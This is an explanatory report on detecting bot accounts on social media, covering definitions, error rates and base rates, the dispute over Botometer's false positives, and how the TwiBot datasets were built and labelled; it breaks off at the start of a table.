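# Telling bot accounts from real users on social platforms: graph and clustering methods, their error rates, and what identity checks add

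## What a bot account is and how detection errors are counted

A bot is a social media account whose posts or actions come from software, without a person deciding on each one. Some bots post storm warnings or new research papers under names that identify them as bots. Others pose as ordinary users to sell things, inflate someone's follower count or make a political slogan look popular. Since around 2010, computer scientists have written programs that try to detect such accounts. Most of that work concerns Twitter (X since 2023), which for years gave researchers free access to its public data. *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty* (Moore, 2023) identified 333 relevant studies in the literature from 2009 to 2020, of which 258 relied wholly or mainly on Twitter. The platforms also run their own detection systems, using data they do not share with outsiders. According to Moore,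 Facebook took action against an average of 1.3 billion fake accounts a quarter between late 2017 and early 2021.

Bot detection infers who or what runs an account from what the account does, which accounts it links to and which it acts in step with. A blunter remedy is to check users' identities. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) recounts that in 2017 commentators were already proposing strict real-name rules as the answer to bots. It is hard to say whether only an identity check can settle if there is "a real person behind the account", because that phrase can mean several things.

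### Automation, common control and coordination

In everyday talk, "bot" can mean an account run by software, one of many accounts that a single party runs and presents as separate people, or an account that acts in concert with others. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that press coverage of "Russian bots" mixed automated accounts with accounts that paid employees ran by hand.

A hybrid account, often called a "cyborg" in the literature, is one that a person and software run together. A Sybil account, a term from computer security, is one of several accounts that a single party controls, by software or by hand, and passes off as different people. Moore instead reserves "sybil" for accounts that people operate manually under a false identity, while the literature review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) uses it for automated accounts with forged identities. Coordinated accounts are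 accounts whose actions match in content or timing more than those of independent users would.

Four simple cases show how the answers come apart:

| Account | Automated? | One party behind several? | Acting in concert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather service's declared bot | Yes | No | No |
| A paid troll typing under twenty names | No | Yes | Usually |
| A fan club promoting a new single | No | No | Yes |
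| A person who posts text written by a chatbot | No | No | No |

A detector can correctly label an account as automated even when the account isn't deceiving anyone. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) covers 28,900 accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19 and had a bot score, a number that rises as an account looks more automated. Among the 1% with the highest scores, 17.8% had a word such as "bot", "preprint" or "medrxiv" in their names, which is typical of accounts that openly share papers.

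Paid trolls are the reverse case. Moore describes an Austrian public relations agency whose staff typed 80,000 to 100,000 comments a year by hand under false identities, for clients that included state-owned rail and bus companies. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared accounts from known influence campaigns with ordinary accounts and found that in some campaigns the two groups behaved much alike. The paper links the difficulty of telling them apart to campaigns that employ real people.

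Twitter (2020) complained that outside tools mistake enthusiastic users for bots. Someone who tweets a hundred times a day about the Super Bowl may just love football, and friends who post together about the environment may be organising a campaign. Twitter had an obvious interest in playing down outside estimates of its bots, but independent work supports the distinction between coordination and automation. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) found that bot scores were "almost completely uncorrelated" with coordination, and one of its tightly coordinated groups consisted of campaigners over women's state pensions. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) found that coordinated accounts were more likely to have high bot scores, but most of them still scored as human-like in two of the three cases where the researchers could check. Bot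 scores are noisy, and noise weakens any correlation, so the UK result may understate the connection, but the pensions campaigners are still very unlikely to have been bots.

Whether an account counts as a bot when a person uses a chatbot to write its posts depends on the definition. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* covers an account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not result from a person. In 2025 a bill proposed to add accounts whose posts "are the result of generative artificial intelligence", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) analysis. Under that wording, someone who asks a chatbot for every post, reads the result and presses send could count as a bot. The bill stalled when a committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to the record for California Legislature's *Assembly Bill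 No. 410* (2025).

Researchers also disagree about how to classify hybrid accounts, which are only partly automated. There is no agreed level of automation at which a user becomes a cyborg, and Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether scheduling one's tweets in advance would be enough. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts any partly automated account as a bot, while *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) counts only fully automated ones. An identity check does not remove the ambiguity, because software can post from a real person's account. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that some users volunteered their real profiles for political automation in the 2017 British general election.

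### How a detector works

A detector starts from features, which are measurable facts about an account. The review *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media* (2021) sorts them into network properties (who follows or reposts whom), activity and timing, and the content of profile and posts. In the data behind *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), bots tended to be newer accounts with smaller networks and incomplete profiles. Plenty of real users fit that description too, so detectors combine many weak clues. These clues also become less useful over time. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) describes traditional text-based detection as ineffective now that bots can post human-like prose.

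In supervised learning, the program receives accounts that somebody has already labelled "bot" or "human" and searches for combinations of features that separate the two. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design, the random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes/no questions about the features and ends in a vote. The account's score is the share of trees that vote "bot", so a score of 0.8 means that 80% of the trees voted "bot", not that 80% of accounts with this score are bots. Users of Botometer, the best-known tool of this type, misread scores this way so often that its makers changed the scale.

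Classifying accounts by their bot scores requires choosing a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bots but also flags more real users by mistake, and no value is correct in itself. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) notes that earlier studies used thresholds from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's scale, which ran from 1 to 5 in the 2026 study. It therefore computed its averages for bots and humans at every threshold from 2.5 to 4, in steps of 0.1.

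Unsupervised methods do not need labels. The researcher defines what makes two accounts similar, such as sharing the same links within seconds of each other, and an algorithm groups the most similar accounts. This can expose accounts that, according to Yang and colleagues, look normal when inspected individually. However, the grouping does not show why the accounts are similar. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* states that its method finds coordination but does not establish intent or authenticity.

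Many of these methods treat accounts as a graph, in which each account is a node and a line between two nodes is an edge. In a social graph, edges stand for friendships, follows or interactions. In a co-action network, they join accounts that did the same things, whether or not the owners have ever been in contact. An edge can carry a weight, and a community is a set of nodes with more or heavier edges among themselves than to the rest. In the British election study, the nodes were 10,782 users, the top 1% by number of retweets. An edge grew heavier the more two users' retweets overlapped, and overlap on obscure tweets counted for more than overlap on popular ones, since thousands of strangers will share a viral post. The researchers removed edges that could easily be due to chance, which left 276,775. A standard algorithm then divided the graph into seven communities, including Conservative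 and Labour supporters, tactical voters and the pensions campaigners.

### Counting the errors

Counting a detector's errors requires knowing which accounts are really bots. Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. People often confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flagged account is human. The two can be very different because the second also depends on the base rate, the true share of bots among the accounts examined.

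On a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 45,000 of the 50,000 bots. It would also flag 47,500 of the 950,000 real users. Only about 49% of the flagged accounts (45,000 ÷ 92,500) would be bots, so the detector would flag more people than bots despite its high recall and low false positive rate.

The sum is an instance of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an account is a bot once the detector has flagged it:

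precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

With the figures above, precision is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.0475), or 0.486. If only 1% of a million accounts are bots and the detector is unchanged, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 bots and 49,500 of the 990,000 people. Precision drops to 9,000 ÷ 58,500, or about 15%, which means more than five in six flagged accounts belong to people.

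A flag multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by the recall divided by the false positive rate, which here is 90 ÷ 5 = 18. On the first platform, this raises the odds from 5:95 to 90:95, just short of even. On the second, it raises them from 1:99 to 18:99. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% on the first platform and 0.1% on the second.

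Counting flags is also a poor way to count bots. In the first example the detector flags 9.25% of accounts when the truth is 5%, and on a platform with no bots at all it would still flag 5%. One can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For the first platform that gives 4.25 ÷ 85, which is the correct figure of 5%. When bots are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. On the 1% platform the detector flags 5.85% of accounts. If its real false positive rate were 5.5% but the analyst assumed 5%, they would report 1% bots when the true figure was about 0.4%.

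Papers on detectors often report the ROC-AUC, a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two bots score 0.9 and 0.4, and three people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bot has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one bot and one person, and the ROC-AUC is 0.83.

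ROC-AUC compares bots with people one pair at a time, so it doesn't depend on the base rate of bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used Botometer to score 4,134 accounts, about 40% of them bots, and then resampled the data so that bots made up 15%, their assumption for Twitter as a whole. The ROC-AUC stayed at 0.85, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

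### Where the labels come from

To calculate these rates, researchers need to know which accounts are bots. They call the labels they take as correct the ground truth, which is hard to obtain for bots. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reviews the public collections of labelled Twitter accounts. In most of them, researchers or hired workers had inspected each account and decided whether it was a bot. Other teams set up honeypots (decoy accounts that attract spammers), bought fake followers from vendors or gathered bots that declare themselves. Some studies use accounts that a platform has removed.

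Each source of labels has its own bias. People are not very good at recognising bots, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people labelling accounts are more likely to call one a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Followers sold by vendors and declared bots give fairly reliable labels, but only for bots that are sold or declared. Platform removals cover only the accounts the platform caught, including any it removed by mistake.

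A detector can learn these quirks instead of learning what bots are like. On one of the most widely used collections, Hays and colleagues could tell bots from humans with 98% accuracy by asking a single yes/no question. One such question was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", which worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. They also trained a more flexible model on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of humans correctly passed, where 0.5 is chance. When the collection left out was one sampled from Twitter's live stream, the model scored 0.78 on accounts from the training collections and 0.52 on the one left out. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) reports a similar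 problem, finding that the emotional tone associated with bots varies substantially between datasets.

Cresci and colleagues object that such tests judge the whole field by supervised detectors alone, which were already known to struggle with unfamiliar accounts, and that methods that look for groups should be judged separately. The objection is fair, but their own description of the data is, if anything, more discouraging. Bots come in batches from one operator and share that operator's habits, so any collection will have its own peculiarities. Undiscovered batches are missing from every collection, and nobody can draw a random sample of all bots. In practice, a published recall figure therefore measures the share of bots detected only among the kinds that someone had already found.

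The definition of a bot also affects the measured error rates. Cresci and colleagues warn that an evaluator who labels hybrid accounts "human" will inflate the false positive rate of a detector built to flag partial automation. Suppose that 9,000 of the 47,500 wrongly flagged people in the 5% example in fact run hybrid accounts. Relabeling those accounts as bots raises precision from 49% to 58% with no change in the detector.

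### Platform data and public data

An outside researcher sees an account's profile, posts, posting times and followers, which is roughly what any visitor sees. The platform also has the IP address behind each login, the phone number or email address given at sign-up, and details of the device and browser, which together can form a "fingerprint" that recurs across accounts. If a paid troll runs twenty accounts from one phone, they may look like twenty people to the researcher, while the platform's login records can show that they share a device. Such records are far better evidence that accounts are under common control than that they are automated, since a person and a script can use the same device.

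Platforms have mostly kept these records to themselves. In 2017 Twitter said it could not share its internal signals through its public interface because people would use them to get around its safeguards. It added that outside research was often inaccurate as a result. Twitter's concern was legitimate, but withholding the signals also left outsiders unable to check its figures, so Moore argues for independent audits. Public data became scarcer in 2023, when X ended free access for researchers. Yang and colleagues say this halted or cancelled many projects.

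X made a small part of the hidden data public on 21 November 2025, when it began to show the country where an account is based, its joining date and its username changes. Huo (2025) reported for NPR on accounts that appeared to belong to British citizens commenting on Scottish independence. The researcher Darren Linvill and his colleagues had long suspected the Iranian government of running them. One of the accounts was now labelled "Connected via Iran Android App", which supported their suspicion more strongly than further reading of the posts was likely to.

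The field can also be wrong. Fortune (2025) found the verified account of the American author Hank Green listed as based in Japan, and noted that travel or a VPN, which disguises a user's location, could cause such errors. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warned that the feature also exposes people to privacy violations and to repression by governments abroad.

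Even with full records, a company cannot get a firm count. Facebook estimated that in 2020 about 16% of its accounts, some 448 million, were duplicate or false. Moore quotes Facebook's yearly caveat that such estimates came from an internal review of a limited sample of accounts and that it had applied "significant judgment" in making them.

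## Botometer: scoring single accounts, and the dispute over false positives

Botometer tried to recognise bots from public data alone. A team at Indiana University put it online in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Anyone could enter a Twitter username and get a score, and researchers could submit long lists through a programming interface (API). *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service was handling over 250,000 requests a day. Elon Musk's side used it in the 2022 dispute with Twitter. Many published figures for the share of bots in an election or a health debate rest on its scores, so if the scores are wrong, a good part of the academic work on bots is wrong too.

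### From tweets to a score

For each username, the program fetched up to 200 of the account's latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it, and turned them into features. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) lists 1,150 of them in six groups: the profile, the account's contacts, its network of retweets and mentions, its timing, its wording and its emotional tone. Some are as simple as the number of digits in the username. Others summarise a distribution. The gaps between consecutive tweets, for example, yielded eight features, including the minimum, maximum, mean and median. Many features overlapped, and the ten most useful were enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.9.

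A random forest then learned from labelled accounts which combinations point to a bot. The first version was trained on about 15,000 accounts attracted by honeypots and 16,000 human accounts. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, reported a ROC-AUC of 0.95 from cross-validation, repeatedly training the model on nine tenths of the labelled accounts and testing it on the rest. They warned that this probably overstated the tool's current accuracy, because the labelled accounts were old. The labels were also doubtful. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that the researchers who collected the honeypot accounts had called them "content polluters" and never claimed that they were automated.

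Many users mistook the share of decision trees that classified an account as a bot for the probability that it was one. Version 3, released in May 2018, therefore rescaled this share with a curve fitted to the training data. In a collection of half bots and half people, about 80% of accounts with a rescaled score of 0.8 would be bots. The website multiplied the rescaled score by five, so it showed 0.8 as 4 out of 5.

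On Twitter, far fewer than half of all accounts were bots. Version 3 therefore added a second number, the "complete automation probability" (CAP), which applies Bayes' rule with an assumed base rate of 15%:

CAP = 0.15 × P(S | bot) ÷ [0.15 × P(S | bot) + 0.85 × P(S | human)]

P(S | bot) is how often bots in the training data get the score S, and P(S | human) is how often people do. With ideal calibration, a score of 4 out of 5 is four times as common among bots as among people, so its CAP is (0.15 × 4) ÷ (0.15 × 4 + 0.85), or 41%. At 2.5, the threshold that studies used most often, the CAP is 15%, the same as for an account picked at random. An account is more likely to be a bot than a person only if its score is above 4.25.

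In version 4, the CAP became the probability that an account "with the given score or higher" is automated, according to *Botometer V4* (2020), an announcement from CNetS, the team's research centre. This is the precision of a threshold set at the account's own score. It will usually exceed the chance that this particular account is a bot, because it also counts accounts with higher scores.

The larger change in version 4 was its "ensemble of specialised classifiers". The developers had noticed that people behave rather alike while bots differ by type. Fake followers can be recognised because they follow far more accounts than follow them, whereas the most useful feature for detecting older spambots was their use of adjectives. The developers therefore trained a separate random forest for each type of bot and another for humans. Suppose the fake-follower forest gives an account 0.8, the other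 bot forests give it at most 0.3, and the human forest gives it a bot score of 0.4, which counts as 0.6 in favour of "human". The fake-follower forest's 0.8 is the highest value, so it becomes the overall score after calibration. The website also showed the score for each type, so users could see what kind of bot an account supposedly resembled. One type, "astroturf", included accounts that had joined "follow trains", in which users follow one another en masse to gain followers. Gallwitz and Kreil object that human activists do this too.

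### The estimate that 9–15% of accounts were bots

The 15% in the CAP formula came from an earlier version of Botometer. Varol and colleagues collected about a tenth of all public tweets for three months from October 2015. They kept English-language accounts that had tweeted at least 200 times in total and at least 90 times in those three months. They then scored the remaining accounts, about 14 million, with the model trained on the honeypot data.

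They then drew 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range and labelled these 3,000 by hand with the help of four volunteers. The labellers saw examples of bots and humans but had no precise rules, and spent about 35 seconds on each account. When two labellers judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.41. The team dropped accounts that the labellers marked "undecided", so the test excluded the hardest cases.

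To count bots, the researchers chose the threshold that classified the labelled accounts most accurately and counted every account that scored above it. The model trained only on honeypot accounts put 9% of the 14 million accounts above its threshold, and the model trained on the hand-labelled accounts put 15% above its own. The published range of 9% to 15% therefore reflects a difference in training data, not a margin of error, and neither figure is adjusted for the detector's mistakes.

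At the best threshold, the detector flagged 15% of the accounts that the labellers had called human and missed 11% of the bots. These rates probably did not hold across Twitter, since high-scoring accounts made up a far larger share of the hand-labelled sample. If they had held, the detector would have flagged 15% of accounts even if Twitter had no bots. When Varol and colleagues weighted the honeypot model's results to match the 14 million accounts, its accuracy was 86%. If 15% of accounts were bots, calling every account human would have been 85% accurate.

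Varol and colleagues thought even 15% might be too low, because sophisticated bots could have fooled the labellers. That is possible, but it makes the estimate more uncertain in both directions. The figure still became a standard assumption, first in the CAP and then in work by Botometer's critics.

### Testing the tool on politicians and declared bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer version 3 on accounts that seemed clearly human or clearly automated. The sample included 516 German and 502 American politicians, 928 mostly English-language bots, most of which identified themselves as bots, 27 German-language bots, and the surviving accounts from the 2017 hand-labelled sample. They requested a score for every account every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

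The Botometer score, which was meant to work in any language, had an overall ROC-AUC of 0.85, but this varied widely between groups. It was 0.93 for distinguishing American politicians from English-language bots and only 0.76 for distinguishing German politicians from German bots. The sample included just 27 German bots, so the confidence interval for the German figure runs from 0.70 to 0.83, but even the upper end is well below 0.93.

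A study of the 2017 German election had used a threshold of 0.76 (3.8 out of 5). When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser applied it to their data, resampled to contain 15% bots, the tool found only about 20% of the bots, and 59% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Per 100,000 accounts, that is 3,000 bots correctly flagged, 12,000 missed and about 2,100 people wrongly flagged, a false positive rate of only about 2.5%. At this high threshold, the tool wrongly flagged few people but missed most bots, so it neither identified bots reliably nor counted them correctly. With the German politicians and the English-language bots, the share of flagged accounts that were bots fell to 24%.

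The developers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might really be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76. One had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically. Most of the others had not been tweeting.

The scores also changed over time. Within three months, 27.2% of the newly collected bots had daily scores both above and below 0.76, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Some change is normal for a tool that looks at recent tweets, but a study's list of bots can therefore depend on the day the researchers ran the program.

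These tests show that error rates vary a great deal between groups, but they don't give the rate for a typical sample of Twitter users. A bot that posts a poem every hour under the name "poem bot" isn't trying to pass as a person, and a detector that misses it might still catch a fake supporter of a political party. Politicians also tweet differently from ordinary users.

### Checking flagged accounts by hand

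Gallwitz and Kreil also tested Botometer on people whose identity was known. In April 2018, it gave 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter a score above the halfway mark. In May 2019, it did so for only 0.4%. Version 3 had come out on 11 May 2018, with new features, new calibration and 5,970 celebrity accounts added to the training data as examples of humans. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the members of Congress had also been added to the training data. Yang and colleagues describe the added accounts only as celebrities, so this remains a guess. Botometer made more errors on other groups in May 2019, flagging 12% of Nobel laureates, 21.9% of UN Women staff and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa. It also classified 60.7% of a collection of real bots as human.

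The more important part of Gallwitz and Kreil's work examines accounts that Botometer had flagged in actual research, since anyone can find embarrassing mistakes by choosing the right group of people to test. Most of the researchers they contacted would not share their lists of flagged accounts, so they repeated the German election study, in which Keller and Klinger (2019) had reported that bots made up 9.9% of the parties' followers during the campaign. They also obtained the list of "bots" from a study of vaccine tweets by Dunn and colleagues (2020). They sampled each list at fixed intervals, taking every 2,500th or every 1,500th account, so that they could not pick the most embarrassing ones. In addition, they cite two later studies whose authors had checked Botometer's results by hand, by He and colleagues on masks and by Poddar and colleagues on Covid vaccines.

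| Sample | Flagged by Botometer | Accounts checked by hand | Automated accounts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties, 2019 | 270,572 of 521,991 | 109 flagged | 0 |
| Users who tweeted about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 197,971 of 5,124,906 | 121 flagged | 5 |
| Users in the debate about masks | 29 of 500 | All 500 | 0 |
| Users who tweeted about Covid vaccines | 68 of 675 | 68 flagged | 1 |

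More than a fifth of the 109 party followers had tweeted only once. Gallwitz and Kreil reproduced this error with a new account, which received nearly the maximum score after a single tweet. Other followers had been silent for months or years, or had let a mobile game post their results. The "vaccine bots" included the World Association for Medical Law, a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The five automated accounts had nothing to do with anti-vaccine propaganda. One was a Dutch feed of research jobs, and another belonged to a hospital doctor who used a service that posted for him.

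From the 109 accounts, Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots among the followers is zero. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts had been bots, a sample of 109 would still have contained none about one time in twenty. So there could have been some 7,300 bots among the flagged accounts, as well as any that Botometer missed. The vaccine sample has a different weakness, because 11 of its original 132 accounts had disappeared by the time of the check, and Twitter's removals of bots could be one reason. Even if all 11 were bots, though, 116 of the 132 flagged accounts, or 88%, belonged to people, so the original bot count is still unreliable, as it is for the followers.

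The critique depends on the manual checks being right. Gallwitz and Kreil looked at the timing of posts, the apps used to send them and the account's conversations with others. For the vaccine accounts, they also searched for the owners on LinkedIn, Facebook and employers' websites and compared photographs, which is close to an informal identity check. When an account uses a doctor's real name, matches her hospital's staff page and chats with her colleagues, it is hard to doubt that it belongs to a real person, though this doesn't prove that she writes every tweet herself.

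An account with one tweet offers almost nothing to inspect. It might belong to someone who tried Twitter once and lost interest, but companies that sell followers also offer accounts that follow others and hardly post. Finding no signs of automation in such an account is therefore weak evidence that it belongs to a human. Gallwitz and Kreil did not report testing themselves on a set of accounts that included hidden bots, so their own error rate is unknown. Yang and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which people failed to recognise a newer kind of spambot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that untrained labellers fail on such accounts, but believe that experienced researchers can succeed if they combine software with close inspection.

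Manual inspection can therefore confirm that some accounts are bots, because they declare their software or post with timing no person could manage, and that others are people, because their owners' lives can be traced. The remaining accounts should stay "undecided". Among the party followers, too many single-tweet accounts would fall into that group to support the claim that none was a bot. The finding about the vaccine accounts is much more secure because so many of their owners could be identified.

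### Is counting by threshold circular?

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that the usual way of counting bots would fail in principle. A typical study scores every account, picks a threshold and reports the share above it. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible will call an account with features x a bot only if

p × P(x | bot) > (1 − p) × P(x | human),

where p is the share of bots in the population. If p is small, the evidence from the features has to be stronger, so the right threshold is higher. Choosing a threshold therefore amounts to assuming a value for p. But p is what the study set out to measure. Researchers who expect many bots will choose a low threshold and find many, and those who expect few will choose a high one.

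The result does depend on the threshold, as critics charged. Among the same party followers, 67% count as bots at a threshold of 2.5 and 51.8% at 3.8. The result also depends on the version of the tool. Keller and Klinger also used 3.8 but found 9.9%, probably with version 2, before the new calibration spread out scores that had bunched in the middle of the scale.

Logically, however, the argument applies only to raw counts. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on p, so anyone who knows both can correct the flagged share. Suppose 10% of accounts are bots. A low threshold with 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate flags 27% of accounts, and a high one with 50% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 6.8%. The correction gives (27 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) in the first case and (6.8 − 2) ÷ (50 − 2) in the second. Both equal 10%, and neither calculation requires knowing p beforehand.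 Gallwitz and Kreil partly allow for this, since their formal claim concerns "unvalidated" results. But their further claim that there is little hope of such tools having any value for estimating prevalence does not follow.

The correction fails if the error rates come from a different population. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data, a threshold of 3.8 gave a recall of about 20% and a false positive rate of about 2.5%. Among the party followers, 51.8% scored above 3.8, so correcting with these rates would put the share of bots at about 280%. Unlike Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's sample, the party followers included large numbers of inactive accounts.

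Some studies did validate their threshold. Pew Research Center, which attributed two thirds of tweeted links to popular websites to automated accounts, chose 0.43 because it was the most accurate threshold on 206 accounts that others had labelled by hand. This is better than picking a round number, but some circularity remains, because the most accurate threshold depends on the mix of bots and people in the labelled sample. The raw count of flagged accounts is also correct only if the number of people wrongly flagged equals the number of bots missed.

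Researchers can avoid relying on a threshold by drawing a random sample from the population of interest and labelling it by hand, as He and colleagues did with 500 users in the debate about masks. Finding no bots in a sample of that size suggests that fewer than about 0.6% of the users in that debate were recognisable bots. Botometer could reduce the labelling needed if researchers labelled a few hundred accounts in each score range and weighted the results by the number of accounts in each range. Varol and colleagues had the labels to do this in 2017, but they based their published estimate on a count of accounts above a threshold. Any estimate from hand labelling still depends on how accurately people label the accounts.

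### The developers' replies

The developers agree with part of the criticism. In their handbook chapter, Yang and colleagues call it problematic to treat every account above an arbitrary threshold as a bot, particularly since some accounts mix automation with manual posting. They recommend using a statistical test to compare the whole distribution of scores between two groups, such as the followers of two politicians. They advise researchers who need a yes-or-no label to repeat the analysis at several thresholds. For high accuracy on unfamiliar accounts, the best course is to label some accounts from the debate being studied and train a new classifier on them.

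Comparing score distributions avoids choosing a threshold, but it assumes that people in both groups score alike. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against the method because their human groups had visibly different distributions. If one politician has more inactive followers than another, the comparison will show a difference in "bots" where none exists. Trying several thresholds does not fix this problem either.

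A second reply, which is partly right, is that critics and users misread the score and that the CAP was more suitable. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also tested a CAP threshold of 0.25, which another study had used, and reported as a failing that only 55% of the flagged accounts were bots. But a CAP of 0.25 means a one-in-four chance of automation, so a list of accounts at or above that level should contain many people. The error was in the other study, which treated all the flagged accounts as bots. Still, the CAP is accurate only if its assumed base rate is, and 15% seems far too high for the debates about masks and vaccines.

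Third, the tool kept changing. The developers presented version 4 as better at recognising unfamiliar accounts, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that it performed better overall than the version they had tested. But version 4's training data included their test accounts, so those accounts can no longer show how well the tool classifies accounts it wasn't trained on. The developers say it still transfers poorly between datasets. In May 2022, Gallwitz and Kreil found that President Biden's official account scored 3.8. By then the website warned users that scores for inactive accounts might be inaccurate.

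The developers also wrote an introduction for social scientists, *Botometer 101* (2022). By then many researchers had used Botometer in ways its developers advised against. Where someone later checked the flagged accounts, nearly all were people or could not be shown to be anything else.

### After free data access ended

Botometer could work only while Twitter supplied the data. In 2019 Twitter blanked out a location setting that was an important feature for the detector, and in February 2023 it announced the end of free access to its data. Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, told NPR Illinois (2023) that in the early 2010s about half the papers at some conferences in her field were about Twitter, because "that was the data that we had access to".

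In June 2024 the team, now part of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), replaced the live service, which could not continue in its old form, with Botometer X. OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API* documentation explains that Botometer X looks up scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. These scores come from BotometerLite, a simpler model from 2020 that uses only profile information, such as follower counts, and ignores what the account tweets. The developers accepted some loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. Within Twitter's limits, BotometerLite could score 8.6 million accounts a day, compared with 43,200 for the full version.

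Archived scores don't cover accounts created since the archive was made, or reflect later changes of owner. Repeating Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's daily measurements with the archive would be pointless, because its scores never change. Researchers who have obtained profile data another way can still have it scored, according to the catalogue entry for Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*.

Some researchers continue to work with old Twitter data and bot scores. The 2026 study of health misinformation averaged its results over thresholds from 2.5 to 4, in line with the Botometer developers' advice to try several. Others use different detectors, such as Carnegie Mellon University's BotHunter, which also gives each account a probability and needs a threshold. In *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores*, Ng, Robertson and Carley (2021) recommend a threshold of 0.70 after studying how much BotHunter's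 scores fluctuate.

Much of the work has moved to platforms that still provide data. OSoMe's *Open Source* code collection now includes programs that collect posts from Bluesky and Mastodon and display data from TikTok's research interface. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) studies bots on Reddit. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms, including X, to give researchers access to data, but in their handbook chapter Yang and colleagues were unsure whether researchers would get what they need in practice.

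## TwiBot: graph neural networks and what their test data measure

Botometer scored accounts one at a time, largely from their own profiles and tweets. A bot's operator can disguise both by copying a real user's name and photo and posting mostly harmless tweets. Controlling who follows the account is harder, so detectors built on graph neural networks also use the profiles and tweets of the account's contacts.

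Training such a network requires data on who follows whom. Feng, Tan and colleagues found in *TwiBot-22* (2022) that only two of the 18 datasets in the Botometer team's public repository had any. One was TwiBot-20, which their group at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China had built. The TwiBot-22 dataset is its much larger successor. The group also designed BotRGCN, a detector that papers in 2026 still use for comparison.

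### Crawling Twitter and labelling the accounts

In *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) started from 40 accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, including those of Nancy Pelosi, Amazon and the basketball player Stephen Curry. Between July and September 2020 they collected each account's followers and the accounts it followed, then did the same for those contacts, up to three steps from the original 40. They labelled 11,826 of the roughly 229,600 accounts and used the rest only as neighbours.

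Five paid annotators judged each account after reading a list of typical signs of a bot, such as identical repeated tweets or links to phishing sites. The researchers used only the votes of annotators who had answered more than 80% of a set of clear-cut test questions correctly. If four of the five annotators agreed, their verdict became the label. Otherwise the researchers sent the account a simple question by direct message and judged the reply. They examined the remaining accounts themselves and discarded those on which they could not agree. The researchers skipped this process for accounts with Twitter's blue badge and labelled them human, because in 2020 the badge meant that Twitter had confirmed whose account it was.

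The crawl for TwiBot-22 started in January 2022 from the account of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. At each step, the program favoured contacts with very high or very low values on some measure, such as follower count, or contacts unlike the account it had just visited. This made the collection more varied, so its 14% share of bots is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole.

Labelling a million accounts by hand was not feasible, so seventeen researchers from the group labelled 1,000, with five votes on each. The group then ran fifteen rough automatic labellers on the whole collection. Eight were hand-written rules based on features such as spam keywords and the verified badge, and seven were classifiers trained on 800 of the hand-labelled accounts. A program called Snorkel weighted and combined their outputs, and a final classifier trained on the result assigned the labels. On the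 other 200 hand-labelled accounts, these labels matched the researchers' labels 90.5% of the time.

| | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|
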